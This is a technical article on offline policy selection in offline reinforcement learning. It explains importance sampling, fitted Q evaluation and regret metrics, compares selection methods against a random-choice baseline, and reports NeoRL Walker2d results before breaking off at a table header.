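# Can offline policy evaluation beat a random choice when picking an offline RL policy to deploy?

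## Choosing a trained policy from logged data alone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its decisions after observing what follows. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it instead learns a decision policy from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, without interacting further with the environment. This appeals to hospitals, robot makers and online businesses, which may hold years of such records and for which trying an untested policy can be expensive or dangerous.

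Offline RL training usually produces many policies, and someone has to decide which one to deploy. Choosing from logged data alone is called offline policy selection (OPS). The usual approach is to estimate how well each candidate would perform and pick the one with the highest estimate. In some experiments this picked policies close to the best available, and in others it did no better than choosing at random.

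### The setting

A coupon scheme at the ride-hailing company Lyft shows the parts. Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, treated each week as one decision about each rider. The *state* is what the policy can observe before it acts, in this case one of eight customer types, from "champion" to "dormant", which depend on how recently and how often the rider travelled in the past 28 days and how much they spent. The *action* is to send a discount coupon or to send nothing. The *reward* is a measure of the business value that the rider generated that week. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Its *value* is its expected *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

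$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\Big]$$

H is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The Lyft team used a γ of 0.9, so a reward ten weeks away counts about a third as much as the same reward today.

The team had 68 weeks of records. Lyft's past way of handing out coupons is the *behavior policy*, the term for the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log. The team derived a new policy from the first 52 weeks and evaluated it using a model of rider behavior fitted to the last 16. In that model, the new policy produced 19% higher customer lifetime value than the behavior policy and 8% higher than a policy that maximizes immediate reward. No rider had yet received a coupon from the new policy, and the team had only proposed a live A/B test.

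### Where the candidates come from

The coupon problem has sixteen combinations of state and action, few enough to solve exactly once we have the model. Robots and video games have far too many, so developers train neural networks, and every training run depends on choices that nobody can settle in advance. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) varied the algorithm, network size, learning rate and number of training steps, producing 256 policies for each of ten simulated control tasks. One algorithm, behavior cloning, uses supervised learning to imitate the actions in the dataset. Another, D4PG, sought high estimated value without any constraint to stay near the logged actions. The team then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value, and these values varied widely.

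*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, of 162,864 policies from ten algorithms on 114 datasets. No algorithm was best throughout. A method that imitates short sequences of actions led on continuous control, while plain behavior cloning on a filtered part of the data led on Atari games. In 92% of the pairings of algorithm and dataset, performance varied more across settings than across random seeds, so a careless choice of settings can greatly reduce performance. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of seed mattered about as much as the choice of settings.

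A single training setting can change how well a policy performs. Implicit Q-learning, a popular offline algorithm, has a setting that controls how far its value estimates lean toward the best logged actions. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis*, point out that the most useful level often depends on the task and the dataset, which makes it hard to tune without running the policies. It also matters when training stops. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained four offline algorithms with three seeds each, saved snapshots at growing intervals, and ran them all. The algorithms behaved so differently from task to task that choosing an algorithm and a snapshot without such runs looked difficult.

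### Why held-out data give no validation score

In supervised learning, developers routinely solve this problem by setting aside some labelled examples, having each model predict the labels and keeping the model with the fewest errors. The same labels can be used to test every model because the right answer doesn't depend on which model is being tested.

A logged reward reflects only the action that the behavior policy took. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021), who studied treatment policies for sepsis, explain that a candidate policy may choose a different action in the same state, so the returns in the held-out data are not the returns it would get. A coupon log, for example, records what a rider did after receiving a coupon but not what the same rider would have done without one. The mismatch grows with every step, because a different action this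 week leads to a different state next week.

Choosing the policy with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that best predicts held-out actions, can result in a policy far worse than the best candidate. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that on one simulated robot task, the best policy succeeded 80.7% of the time and the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On another task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The loss was lowest early in training, but the best performance came much later, often while the loss was rising. Using more validation data did not help.

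By contrast, *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that error on held-out actions tracked returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. But this error measures how closely a policy imitates the behavior policy, so it can guide the choice only where closer imitation brings a higher return.

Without a dependable score, a practitioner also has no principled way to decide when to stop training. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore reports the tenth percentile of performance over the last tenth of training, pooled across five seeds, because an average would hide the risk of stopping at an arbitrary point.

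### The pipeline

Tang and Wiens adapt the supervised routine by replacing the validation score with an estimate:

1. Split the logged episodes into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train N candidate policies on the training set, each with a different algorithm, setting, seed or stopping point.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate from the validation set.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest estimate.
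5. Deploy it.

The third step is offline policy evaluation (OPE), which estimates a policy's expected return from data that another policy collected. Many papers call this "off-policy evaluation". OPS is the broader task of choosing a policy from the candidate set. OPE is the most common way to do this, but a selection method doesn't have to estimate values.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that some estimators are no longer guaranteed to be right on average if the evaluation data also helped to train the policy. Paine and colleagues nevertheless used the same data for both. Their workflow ends with a trial of the top k candidates in the real environment, so they need the logged data only to produce a shortlist.

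A single split into training and validation data can mislead when informative episodes are scarce. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) gives an example in which only one kind of episode reveals the best policy, and the dataset contains just three copies of it. A random split into equal halves puts at least one copy in each half with probability 0.754. Otherwise, either the training half has no copy and the algorithm never learns the best policy, or the validation half has none and the best policy scores poorly. The remedy is to repeat the split many times and choose by the average score.

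### The habit of tuning in the real environment

Most research papers on offline RL skip the third and fourth steps. They train policies under many settings, run them all in the simulator and report the best. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of conservative Q-learning, an influential algorithm that holds down the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Its developers built it on online algorithms that others had already tuned for the same environments, then tuned the step size by running the resulting policies. Other developers fix the number of training steps beforehand and use the final policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) describes this as the common practice, with an online test still used to judge the result. *An Empirical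 Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) notes that standard algorithms rarely include validation on held-out data.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, classify deployment procedures by when they involve interaction with the environment. In the strict case, a developer trains one policy and deploys it. In the looser cases, the developer tests several policies before deployment, switches between them afterwards, or keeps training the deployed policy on new data. Many papers described as offline test policies before deployment, usually without stating how many test episodes they used. The practice continues in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which for its offline experiments swept the settings separately for each environment, as the baseline's own developers had done, kept the best combination and reran it with 20 more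 seeds.

Choosing policies by their online results may be defensible for comparing algorithms under equal conditions, but it means that published scores often depend on information a hospital or a delivery firm would not have. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) therefore asks researchers to state an online evaluation budget, which is the number of policies that may run in the real environment before the final choice, with one as the strictest budget. The preferred algorithm could change with the budget on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

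### Importance sampling

A deployer with a budget of one needs an estimator. Importance sampling reweights the logged returns according to how likely the candidate was to take the logged actions. If the log holds m episodes, and episode j has return G⁽ʲ⁾, the estimate is

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\rho^{(j)}G^{(j)},\qquad \rho^{(j)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(j)}\mid s_t^{(j)})}{\pi_b(a_t^{(j)}\mid s_t^{(j)})}$$

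where π_b is the behavior policy. Suppose that Lyft sent coupons to 20% of a certain type of rider and a candidate would send them to 80%. For a one-week episode, a rider with a coupon gets weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a rider without one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Now let the log contain ten such riders, three with coupons who brought in 6 each and seven without who brought in 2 each. The estimate is (3 × 4 × 6 + 7 × 0.25 × 2)/10 = 7.55, which is more than any rider in the log brought in. The cause is chance: three riders received coupons where the behavior policy would send two on average.

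Weighted importance sampling repairs this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{j}\rho^{(j)}G^{(j)}}{\sum_{j}\rho^{(j)}}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 13.75 and the estimate falls to 5.49, close to the 5.2 the candidate would earn if the two averages held (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). The plain form is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs, provided that π_b is known and gives some probability to every action the candidate might take. The weighted form has some bias, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that its variance can be much lower and that it still converges on the true value as data accumulate.

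Both forms become less reliable over long episodes, because the weight is a product with one factor for every step. In the coupon example, four weeks would give a single rider a weight of 4⁴ = 256. A step-wise version reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot have influenced it. If a candidate is deterministic, an episode gets zero weight when the behavior policy departed from the candidate's choices even once. Analysts often evaluate a slightly randomized version of such a candidate instead, for example one that gives the other actions 1% probability.

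The formula also needs the behavior policy's probabilities, which companies often do not record. Fu and colleagues mention logs from systems that mix machine learning with hand-coded business rules. They estimated the missing probabilities by behavior cloning.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which needs no such probabilities. It learns an action-value function Q(s,a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the candidate from then on. Starting from an arbitrary Q₀, each round computes a target for every logged transition (s, a, r, s′) and fits a new function to the targets by ordinary regression:

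$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(s_i',\pi(s_i')\big),\qquad Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Le and colleagues wrote this with costs instead of rewards, which changes nothing in the procedure. Say a new rider received a coupon, generated a reward of 5 and became a loyalist. If the current Q puts the candidate's action for a loyalist at 20, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. After K rounds the estimate of the candidate's value is the average over the initial states of the m logged episodes:

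$$\hat v_{\mathrm{FQE}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Q_K\big(s_1^{(j)},\pi(s_1^{(j)})\big)$$

For a stochastic policy, both formulas average over its actions instead of using π(s). Paine and colleagues also tried averaging over all logged states, but this ranked their policies slightly less well.

The state s′ in the target comes from the log, but the candidate policy chooses the action π(s′), and the log may contain no similar action. The regression then has to extrapolate, and errors in one round carry over into the targets for the next.

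### Learned simulators and combinations

The Lyft team used a learned simulator. In this approach, the analyst fits models to predict the next state and the reward, runs the candidate policy in them, and averages the simulated returns. If 30 of 100 "promising" riders with a coupon became champions the following week, the simulator moves such riders to "champion" with probability 0.3. The Lyft team also weighted the records to correct for the company's past targeting. With eight states and two actions, every combination appeared often in their data, but when the state is a camera image, predicting the next state is itself a hard problem.

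Doubly robust estimators combine the approaches. They start from a model's prediction and correct it using the model's importance-weighted errors on logged rewards. In the one-step case, the estimate is V̂(s) + ρ(r − R̂(s,a)), where ρ is the importance weight, r is the logged reward, R̂ is the predicted reward, and V̂ is the average of R̂ over the candidate policy's actions.

These methods also differ in how much computation they need. Importance sampling needs one fitted model of the behavior policy, however many candidates there are, whereas FQE needs a new training run for each candidate. Nearly all of the methods have settings, such as the form of the regression in FQE, the length of the simulated episodes, or the amount of blurring. Someone must choose these without a validation score, which is the same problem as choosing the policy.

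### Accurate values and correct orderings

To choose a policy, one needs only to know which candidate is best. An estimator can be far off on every value and still get that right, as a small invented example makes plain:

| Candidate | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 11 |

Estimator A selects the best policy despite being off by 20 on every estimate, whereas Estimator B is never off by more than 4 and selects the worst. For this reason, Paine et al. and Fu et al. treat estimating policies' values and ranking the policies as separate tasks, and report measures of ranking quality as well as estimation error.

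Liu and colleagues formalize the distinction using a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An OPE method is sound if its estimate lies within ε of J(π) with probability at least 1 − δ. An OPS method is sound if, with the same probability, the policy it returns has a true value within ε of the best candidate's. When all candidates are equally good, any choice satisfies the OPS requirement, but estimating their common value may still be hard.

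The level of the estimates matters again at deployment, because a real system usually already has a working policy, and a new one is worth deploying only if it beats that one. The working policy's value is often known from its record. Suppose it is 14 in the example above. Estimator A then puts all three candidates far above 14, but only the third is actually better, by 1.

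## What a random choice scores and how selection is measured against it

A selection method is useful only if it does better than picking a candidate at random, which takes no effort and ignores the data. Uniform random selection gives every candidate the same chance, so its expected score is the average of the candidates' true values. Researchers can calculate this exactly when they know those values, usually from running every candidate in a simulator.

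### The mean-policy score

Let the N candidates have true values V₁ to V_N, where V_i is short for J(π_i). Uniform random selection picks each with probability 1/N, so its expected value is the plain average of all the candidates' values:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{random}}]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}V_i=\bar V$$

This average is the mean-policy score. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark meant to resemble industrial conditions, uses it as the random baseline. It needs no simulated random picks, so its only noise comes from errors in estimating the true values.

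Many studies report regret instead, meaning the value lost by not having the best candidate. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking*, write the normalized version as

$$\text{regret@}k=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\text{best of chosen }k}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

It is 0 if the k chosen policies include the best candidate, and for k = 1 it is 1 if the method picks the worst. Putting the mean-policy score into the formula gives the expected regret@1 of a random choice:

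$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret@1}_{\text{random}}]=\frac{V_{\max}-\bar V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

Papers differ in how they scale regret. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides it by the gap between the best and worst policy values, whereas Paine and colleagues divide it by the value of the best policy. If ten candidates have values evenly spaced from 0.91 to 1.00, a random pick has an expected regret of 0.5 on the first scale and 0.045 on the second. A regret of 0.05 would be much better than chance on the first scale but slightly worse than chance on the second, so a regret figure is hard to interpret without the random baseline on the same scale.

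### The gain over random as a covariance

Now suppose that a method picks candidate i with probability p_i. The probabilities reflect chance in which episodes entered the log and in how the estimator trained. For one log and a method with no randomness of its own, one p_i is 1 and the rest are 0. The method's expected gain over random is

$$\sum_{i}p_iV_i-\bar V=\sum_{i}\Big(p_i-\frac1N\Big)\big(V_i-\bar V\big)=N\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,V)$$

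The first step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. Their deviations from 1/N therefore sum to zero, so subtracting V̄ inside the second bracket doesn't change the total. The covariance is the average of that product over the N candidates. Selection beats chance on average exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that better candidates tend to be more likely to be picked. Dividing the gain by the gap between the best and worst candidates' values gives the improvement in normalized regret over the random baseline. Liu and colleagues plot this improvement for their Atari experiments.

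If ten policies have values of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, the mean-policy score is 0.55 and the expected regret of a random pick is (1.0 − 0.55)/(1.0 − 0.1) = 0.5. A method that picks the best policy 40% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, scores 0.70 on average. The covariance between a policy's value and its chance of being picked is 0.015, and ten times that is the gain of 0.15 over a random pick. A method that picks the best policy half the time and the worst policy the other half finds the best policy five times as often as a random pick does, but its average score is the same, 0.55.

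### Why rank correlation is not enough

Many studies measure ranking quality by Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between a candidate's true rank and its estimated rank, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Suppose an estimator ranks the worst of the ten policies first and orders the other nine correctly. The worst policy is nine places out and each of the others is one place out, so the squared differences sum to 81 + 9 = 90 and ρ = 1 − 540/990 = 0.45. Despite this moderate correlation, the top pick is worth 0.1, while a random pick would be worth 0.55 on average.

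In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov give two further rankings of ten policies, which are the middle rows here:

| Estimated ranking | Spearman correlation | Value of top pick | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst first, other nine in correct order | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Best five in reverse order, other five correct | 0.76 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Best two correct, other eight in reverse order | −0.02 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
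| Best first, other nine in reverse order | −0.45 | 1.0 | +0.45 |

Rank correlation alone therefore cannot show that selection beats chance, because it depends on errors at every position, while the value of a single pick depends only on which candidate is ranked first. Kendall's coefficient, which Liu and colleagues report, has the same weakness. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6 for the ranking in the first row.

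One badly overestimated candidate can produce a ranking like the first row. This was often why FQE did poorly in the simple control tasks that Liu and colleagues studied. They suspect that FQE usually chooses a good longer shortlist even when its first choice is bad. A good overall ordering is more useful to a deployer who can test a shortlist.

### Random choice with several tries

A deployer who can test b policies in the real environment keeps the best one, so testing more policies improves the expected result even when they are picked at random. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov call this expected result *Expected Online Performance*. They adapted it from *Show Your Work*, in which Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers in natural language processing should report how their best result depends on the number of settings tried.

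Sort the values so that V₁ ≤ … ≤ V_N, and let F(v) be the share of candidates worth v or less. The chance that b independent draws are all worth v or less is F(v)^b. The chance that the best of them is V_i is then the difference between two neighboring terms, which gives

$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,\big[F^b(V_i)-F^b(V_{i-1})\big],\qquad F(V_0)=0$$

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov print this formula with an extra factor of 1/N in front, which must be a mistake. With b = 1 and no ties, each bracket equals 1/N, so the sum is already the mean-policy score, as it should be. For the ten policies, the extra factor would turn 0.55 into 0.055. The original 2019 formula doesn't include it.

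For two draws from the ten policies, the brackets are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19, and the sum is 0.715. This allows the same policy to come up twice. If the two must be different, the expected best is 0.733. The difference grows with the number of tries:

| Policies tried | Expected best, with replacement | Expected best, all different | Expected regret, all different |
|---|---|---|---|
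| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.715 | 0.733 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.917 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

Statisticians have disagreed about which version to use. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the version with replacement underestimates on average what b fresh training runs would achieve, and that the version with different policies is unbiased. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations with 30 trials, the version with replacement had the smallest mean squared error. It also led less often to the wrong conclusion about which of two text classifiers was better. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov cite this result in choosing the version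 with replacement.

That argument is about predicting a future search from a sample of past runs. Judging a selection method on a fixed candidate set is simpler. The method's shortlist contains b different policies, so the random shortlist should too. Drawing with replacement makes the random baseline slightly too low. At b = 10 it gives a random choice a score of 0.951, even though testing all ten policies always finds the best one.

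The Hopper results in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's paper fit drawing policies without replacement. For their three behavior cloning policies, the expected best return is 1,794 with one try, 2,057 with two and 2,179 with three, which is the return of the best policy. With that mean and maximum, drawing two policies with replacement would give at most 2,051, less than the reported 2,057.

Even a random shortlist can have low regret. When N candidates are evenly spaced in value, the expected regret@k of a random shortlist is (N − k)/((k + 1)(N − 1)). For one of their test sets, Jin and colleagues chose ten policies at even intervals across the range of performance and reported regret@3. A random shortlist of three from that set has an expected regret of about 0.19. They compared their method with four estimators but not with a random shortlist.

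Studies also differ in whether they report the average score of the shortlisted policies or the score of the best one, and Qin and colleagues report both. The expected average of a random shortlist equals the mean-policy score whatever its length, but the expected score of its best policy rises as the list grows. A method whose best of five beats the mean-policy score may therefore still do worse than the best of five random picks.

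### How the baseline depends on the candidate set

Suppose a developer adds ten failed policies, all worth almost nothing, to the ten above. The mean-policy score falls from 0.55 to about 0.28. A method that recognizes the failures but picks at random among the rest still averages 0.55, twice the new baseline. If it ranks every working policy above every failure and orders each group at random, its expected rank correlation is 0.75, even though it cannot tell a policy worth 0.2 from one worth 1.0. Beating chance on such a set shows that a method can help a developer avoid deploying a failure, but not that it can choose among policies that all work.

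When the candidate policies are nearly equal, even perfect selection gains little over a random pick. If ten policies have values evenly spaced from 0.991 to 1.000, the gain is only 0.0045. Normalized regret doesn't show how small this is, because it rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so a random pick still has an expected regret of 0.5. If all the values are identical, the formula divides zero by zero. Reporting the gain in the units of the original return avoids both problems.

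The baseline also depends on when in training the candidate policies were saved. In *NeoRL*'s nine Walker2d tasks, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, the average mean-policy score was 0.384 over all saved policies and 0.430 over those from the second half of training. Liu and colleagues therefore made two candidate sets for each Atari game, one with policies saved after 50,000 to 500,000 training steps and one with those saved after 550,000 to 1,000,000, and reported the random baseline's regret separately for each.

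The random baseline also depends on the mix of algorithms. Of the 256 policies that Paine and colleagues trained for each task, 64 came from behavior cloning, 64 from D4PG and 128 from critic regularized regression, which imitates logged actions but favors those with high estimated value. A uniform pick is therefore twice as likely to come from critic regularized regression as from either of the other two. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov point out that a policy's chance of selection is proportional to the chance that the search tried its settings, so a wider or more careless search would have a different random baseline. Evenly spaced test sets like the one Jin and colleagues built remove this variation, but they don't show what a developer would get by picking at random from a real training sweep.

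### Baselines that answer other questions

Paine and colleagues compare their methods with the policy of median value. The median equals the mean in the evenly spaced example, but training often produces policies whose values are skewed. If three of ten policies are worth 0 and seven are worth 0.9, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.63. If seven are worth 0.1 and three are worth 1.0, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.37, so a method could beat the median by a wide margin and still score below the average of a random choice.

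The median policy is also too easy a baseline for a shortlist. Paine and colleagues draw its regret as a line on their plots of regret@5. A random shortlist of five contains at least one policy from the better half about 97% of the time, so a regret below that line is very weak evidence that a selection method beats chance. Many of their regrets were close to zero, which is much stronger evidence.

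A random-action policy is something else again. It ignores the state and acts at random at every step, whereas uniform random selection picks one trained policy and follows it throughout. The two can have very different values. The *NeoRL* results for a medium-quality Walker2d dataset of 999 episodes show how far apart the common reference points lie:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 |
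| Behavior policy | 2,221 |
| Behavior cloning | 2,507 |
| Working policy | 2,547 |

Qin and colleagues made the behavior policy by adding noise to the working policy's actions 20% of the time, so it scores lower than the working policy. Comparing a new policy with the average return in the log therefore makes offline RL look better than comparing it with the working policy. A working policy can also score lower than random actions. On their simulated industrial plant, the low-quality working policy returned −344,311, while random actions returned −317,624.

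Comparing the selected policy with behavior cloning shows whether offline RL improved on imitation. Behavior cloning can also be a candidate, and its value then counts toward the mean. Comparison with the mean shows whether selection did better than choosing without the data, and comparison with the working policy shows whether to deploy the selected policy at all. A policy can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. In the ten-policy example, a method that picks the policy worth 0.7 beats chance by 0.15, but a company whose working policy is worth 0.8 should keep the one it has. If the working policy were worth 0.05, all ten candidates would be better, so even a random pick would be safe.

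### How many tasks and seeds a comparison needs

The score of a single random pick from the ten policies has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a method can easily look good or bad by luck. Suppose the scores of a method's picks vary about as much from task to task, and each task's candidates are spread like these. An average gain of 0.2 would then need about 9 independent tasks to be two standard errors above zero, and a gain of 0.1 would need about 33. A study would need about 65 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 at the usual 5% level.

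Most published comparisons are smaller. Jin and colleagues used 12 tasks with three seeds each. Liu and colleagues used ten runs for each of their simple control settings and five seeds for each candidate set on two Atari games. Studies of this size can detect large gains, such as the 0.45 from perfect selection in the example, but an average gain near zero does not rule out a modest benefit.

Extra seeds cannot fully replace extra tasks, because runs on the same dataset and candidates share whatever is unusual about them. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 0.2 between tasks and 0.2 between seeds within a task. Nine tasks with three seeds each give a standard error of 0.077 for the mean gain. Using 30 seeds per task reduces it only to 0.068, while spreading the original 27 runs over 27 tasks reduces it to 0.054.

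Counting the tasks where the selected policy beats the candidates' mean is simpler, but the chance of winning by luck depends on how the candidates' values are spread. If the values are evenly spaced, a random pick beats the mean half the time and would win five out of five independent tasks about 3% of the time. If three candidates fail and the other seven are equally good, a random pick beats the mean 70% of the time and would win all five about 17% of the time.

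Measuring the policies' true values accurately also takes enough test episodes. Qin and colleagues ran each policy for 1,000 episodes, ten times as many as Paine and colleagues. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 episodes leave a standard error of 0.05 on each value, half the gap between neighboring policies in the example. With many candidates, part of the apparent best policy's lead then tends to be luck. This inflates the measured regret of every method, including random selection, so it distorts the difference between two methods' regrets less than it distorts either regret alone.

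## Experiments in which offline estimates did no better than a random choice

*NeoRL*, the benchmark that uses the mean-policy score as its random baseline, provides the most direct evidence that choosing a policy by its offline estimate can fail. The 2021 preprint and 2022 conference paper by Qin and colleagues differ in their candidate policies, estimators and the wording of their conclusions. Two later papers, one on industrial and financial tasks and one on Atari games, also tested selection methods against a random choice.

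### FQE on nine walking datasets

The preprint's selection experiment used Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot. Qin and colleagues first trained a controller online and saved versions of it that earned about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return. Each of these low-, medium- and high-quality policies then produced datasets of 99, 999 and 9,999 episodes, giving nine tasks. The datasets are deliberately narrow, like the records of a real plant, whose operators tend to stick to what they know. Earlier benchmarks often included data from policies that explored widely.

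On each dataset, the team trained several offline algorithms under a grid of settings and saved a policy every 25 epochs of 1,000 training steps each. Most runs lasted 200 epochs and typically yielded eight policies, while runs of conservative Q-learning (CQL) lasted 300 and typically yielded twelve. Each task had hundreds of candidates. The main analysis used only policies from the second half of training, because earlier ones can be erratic. The team ran FQE three times on these candidates with different random seeds. They rescaled the true returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1, so a policy's score is one minus its normalized regret.

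| Data quality and episodes | Rank correlation | Top pick | Best of top three | Mean-policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 99 | −0.282 | 0.182 | 0.366 | 0.335 |
| Low, 999 | 0.118 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.390 |
| Low, 9,999 | 0.341 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.427 |
| Medium, 99 | −0.152 | 0.264 | 0.832 | 0.473 |
| Medium, 999 | −0.131 | 0.006 | 0.240 | 0.466 |
| Medium, 9,999 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.459 |
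| High, 99 | −0.116 | 0.274 | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| High, 999 | −0.216 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.388 |
| High, 9,999 | 0.296 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.448 |
| Average | −0.005 | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.430 |

The policy with the highest FQE estimate scored below the mean-policy score on all nine tasks. On six of them it scored under 0.04, making it one of the worst policies available. On the medium dataset with 999 episodes, it scored within 1% of the bottom of the range. The working policy on that task returned 2,547, and the best CQL policy returned 2,977.

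Testing FQE's top few policies online and deploying the best one would not have beaten a random choice. The best of its top three scored below the mean-policy score on six tasks, and so did the best of its top five, which averaged 0.334. A single random pick would average 0.430, and the best of five random picks would score higher.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every candidate scored either 0 or 1. Nine independent random picks would then average 0.091 or less only if all nine scored 0, which has a probability of about 0.6%. However, the tasks are not independent, because they share one robot and one estimator, and the three datasets of each quality come from the same behavior policies. A single weakness of FQE on Walker2d could therefore account for all nine results.

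With the larger datasets, the estimates ranked the candidate policies somewhat sensibly overall but put very bad ones at the top. The average rank correlation rose from −0.18 with 99 episodes to 0.25 with 9,999, while the top pick's average fell from 0.24 to 0.015. This may not hold elsewhere, because there were only three tasks at each dataset size and each dataset had its own candidates.

The mix of candidates should have made the mean-policy score easy to beat, since a selection method only had to recognize and avoid the weak algorithms. One of these, MOPO, trains its policy inside a learned simulator and did badly on Walker2d. Even its best policy, found by running them all, fell short of the working policy on all nine datasets. The grid contained 16 combinations of settings for MOPO but only four for BCQ, which keeps its actions close to those in the data and did much better.

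FQE's choice also varied with its random seed, even with the same data and candidates. On the medium and high datasets with 99 episodes, its top pick averaged 0.264 and 0.274 over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.353 and 0.379. Scores cannot go below 0, so these figures imply that, on each dataset, one run picked a policy that scored roughly 0.7 or 0.8 and the other two picked policies that scored at most slightly above 0.1.

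FQE did worse when the candidates included policies from the first half of training. The rank correlation was still close to zero, at 0.007. The top pick averaged 0.048, against a mean-policy score of 0.384, and again fell below the mean on all nine tasks. Qin and colleagues concluded that FQE works better once policies have trained for a while, but it did not come close to matching a random pick in either case.

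### How far the Walker2d result reaches

This evidence is strong but narrow, because the selection scores cover only one environment and one estimator. Two details of how Qin and colleagues ran FQE may also have worsened its results.

They averaged each candidate's estimated value over states drawn from the whole dataset, not just the states in which episodes begin. This measures how well a policy would do if it took over partway through a logged episode. A policy that keeps a moving robot upright but lets it fall from a standing start might get a high estimate and a low return in the simulator. But Paine and colleagues lost little by averaging over all logged states, so this choice alone probably doesn't explain why a top-ranked policy would have a return near the bottom of the range.

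Qin and colleagues ran FQE with the default settings that Paine and colleagues had suggested for different tasks. The estimates tended to explode, so the team limited the regression targets to a range 40% wider than the rewards in the validation data would allow. Better settings might have led to better choices, but *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that OPE methods generally need online data to calibrate their own settings. Running FQE with defaults is therefore a fair test of what someone without a simulator could do, even if it understates what the method can achieve.

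### The larger NeoRL study

The conference version covers 52 tasks in seven domains: three simulated robots, an industrial plant, stock trading, energy storage in buildings and sales promotion. Qin and colleagues changed several parts of the selection experiment. They added weighted importance sampling as a second estimator and calculated FQE's values at initial states. They kept only the last policy from each training run, except for behavior cloning, where they used error on held-out actions to decide when to stop training. The estimators used a separate test dataset, a tenth the size of the training set and collected by a different policy of similar quality.

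The study also asked a different question. In the preprint, FQE had to choose among the policies of all the algorithms together. In the conference version, each estimator chose one policy for each algorithm, and Qin and colleagues then ranked the algorithms by the true returns of the chosen policies. They compared this with online selection, which runs every policy and keeps the best. The table gives average ranks over the 52 tasks, where 1 is best and 10 is worst:

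| Policy | Online selection | FQE | Weighted importance sampling |
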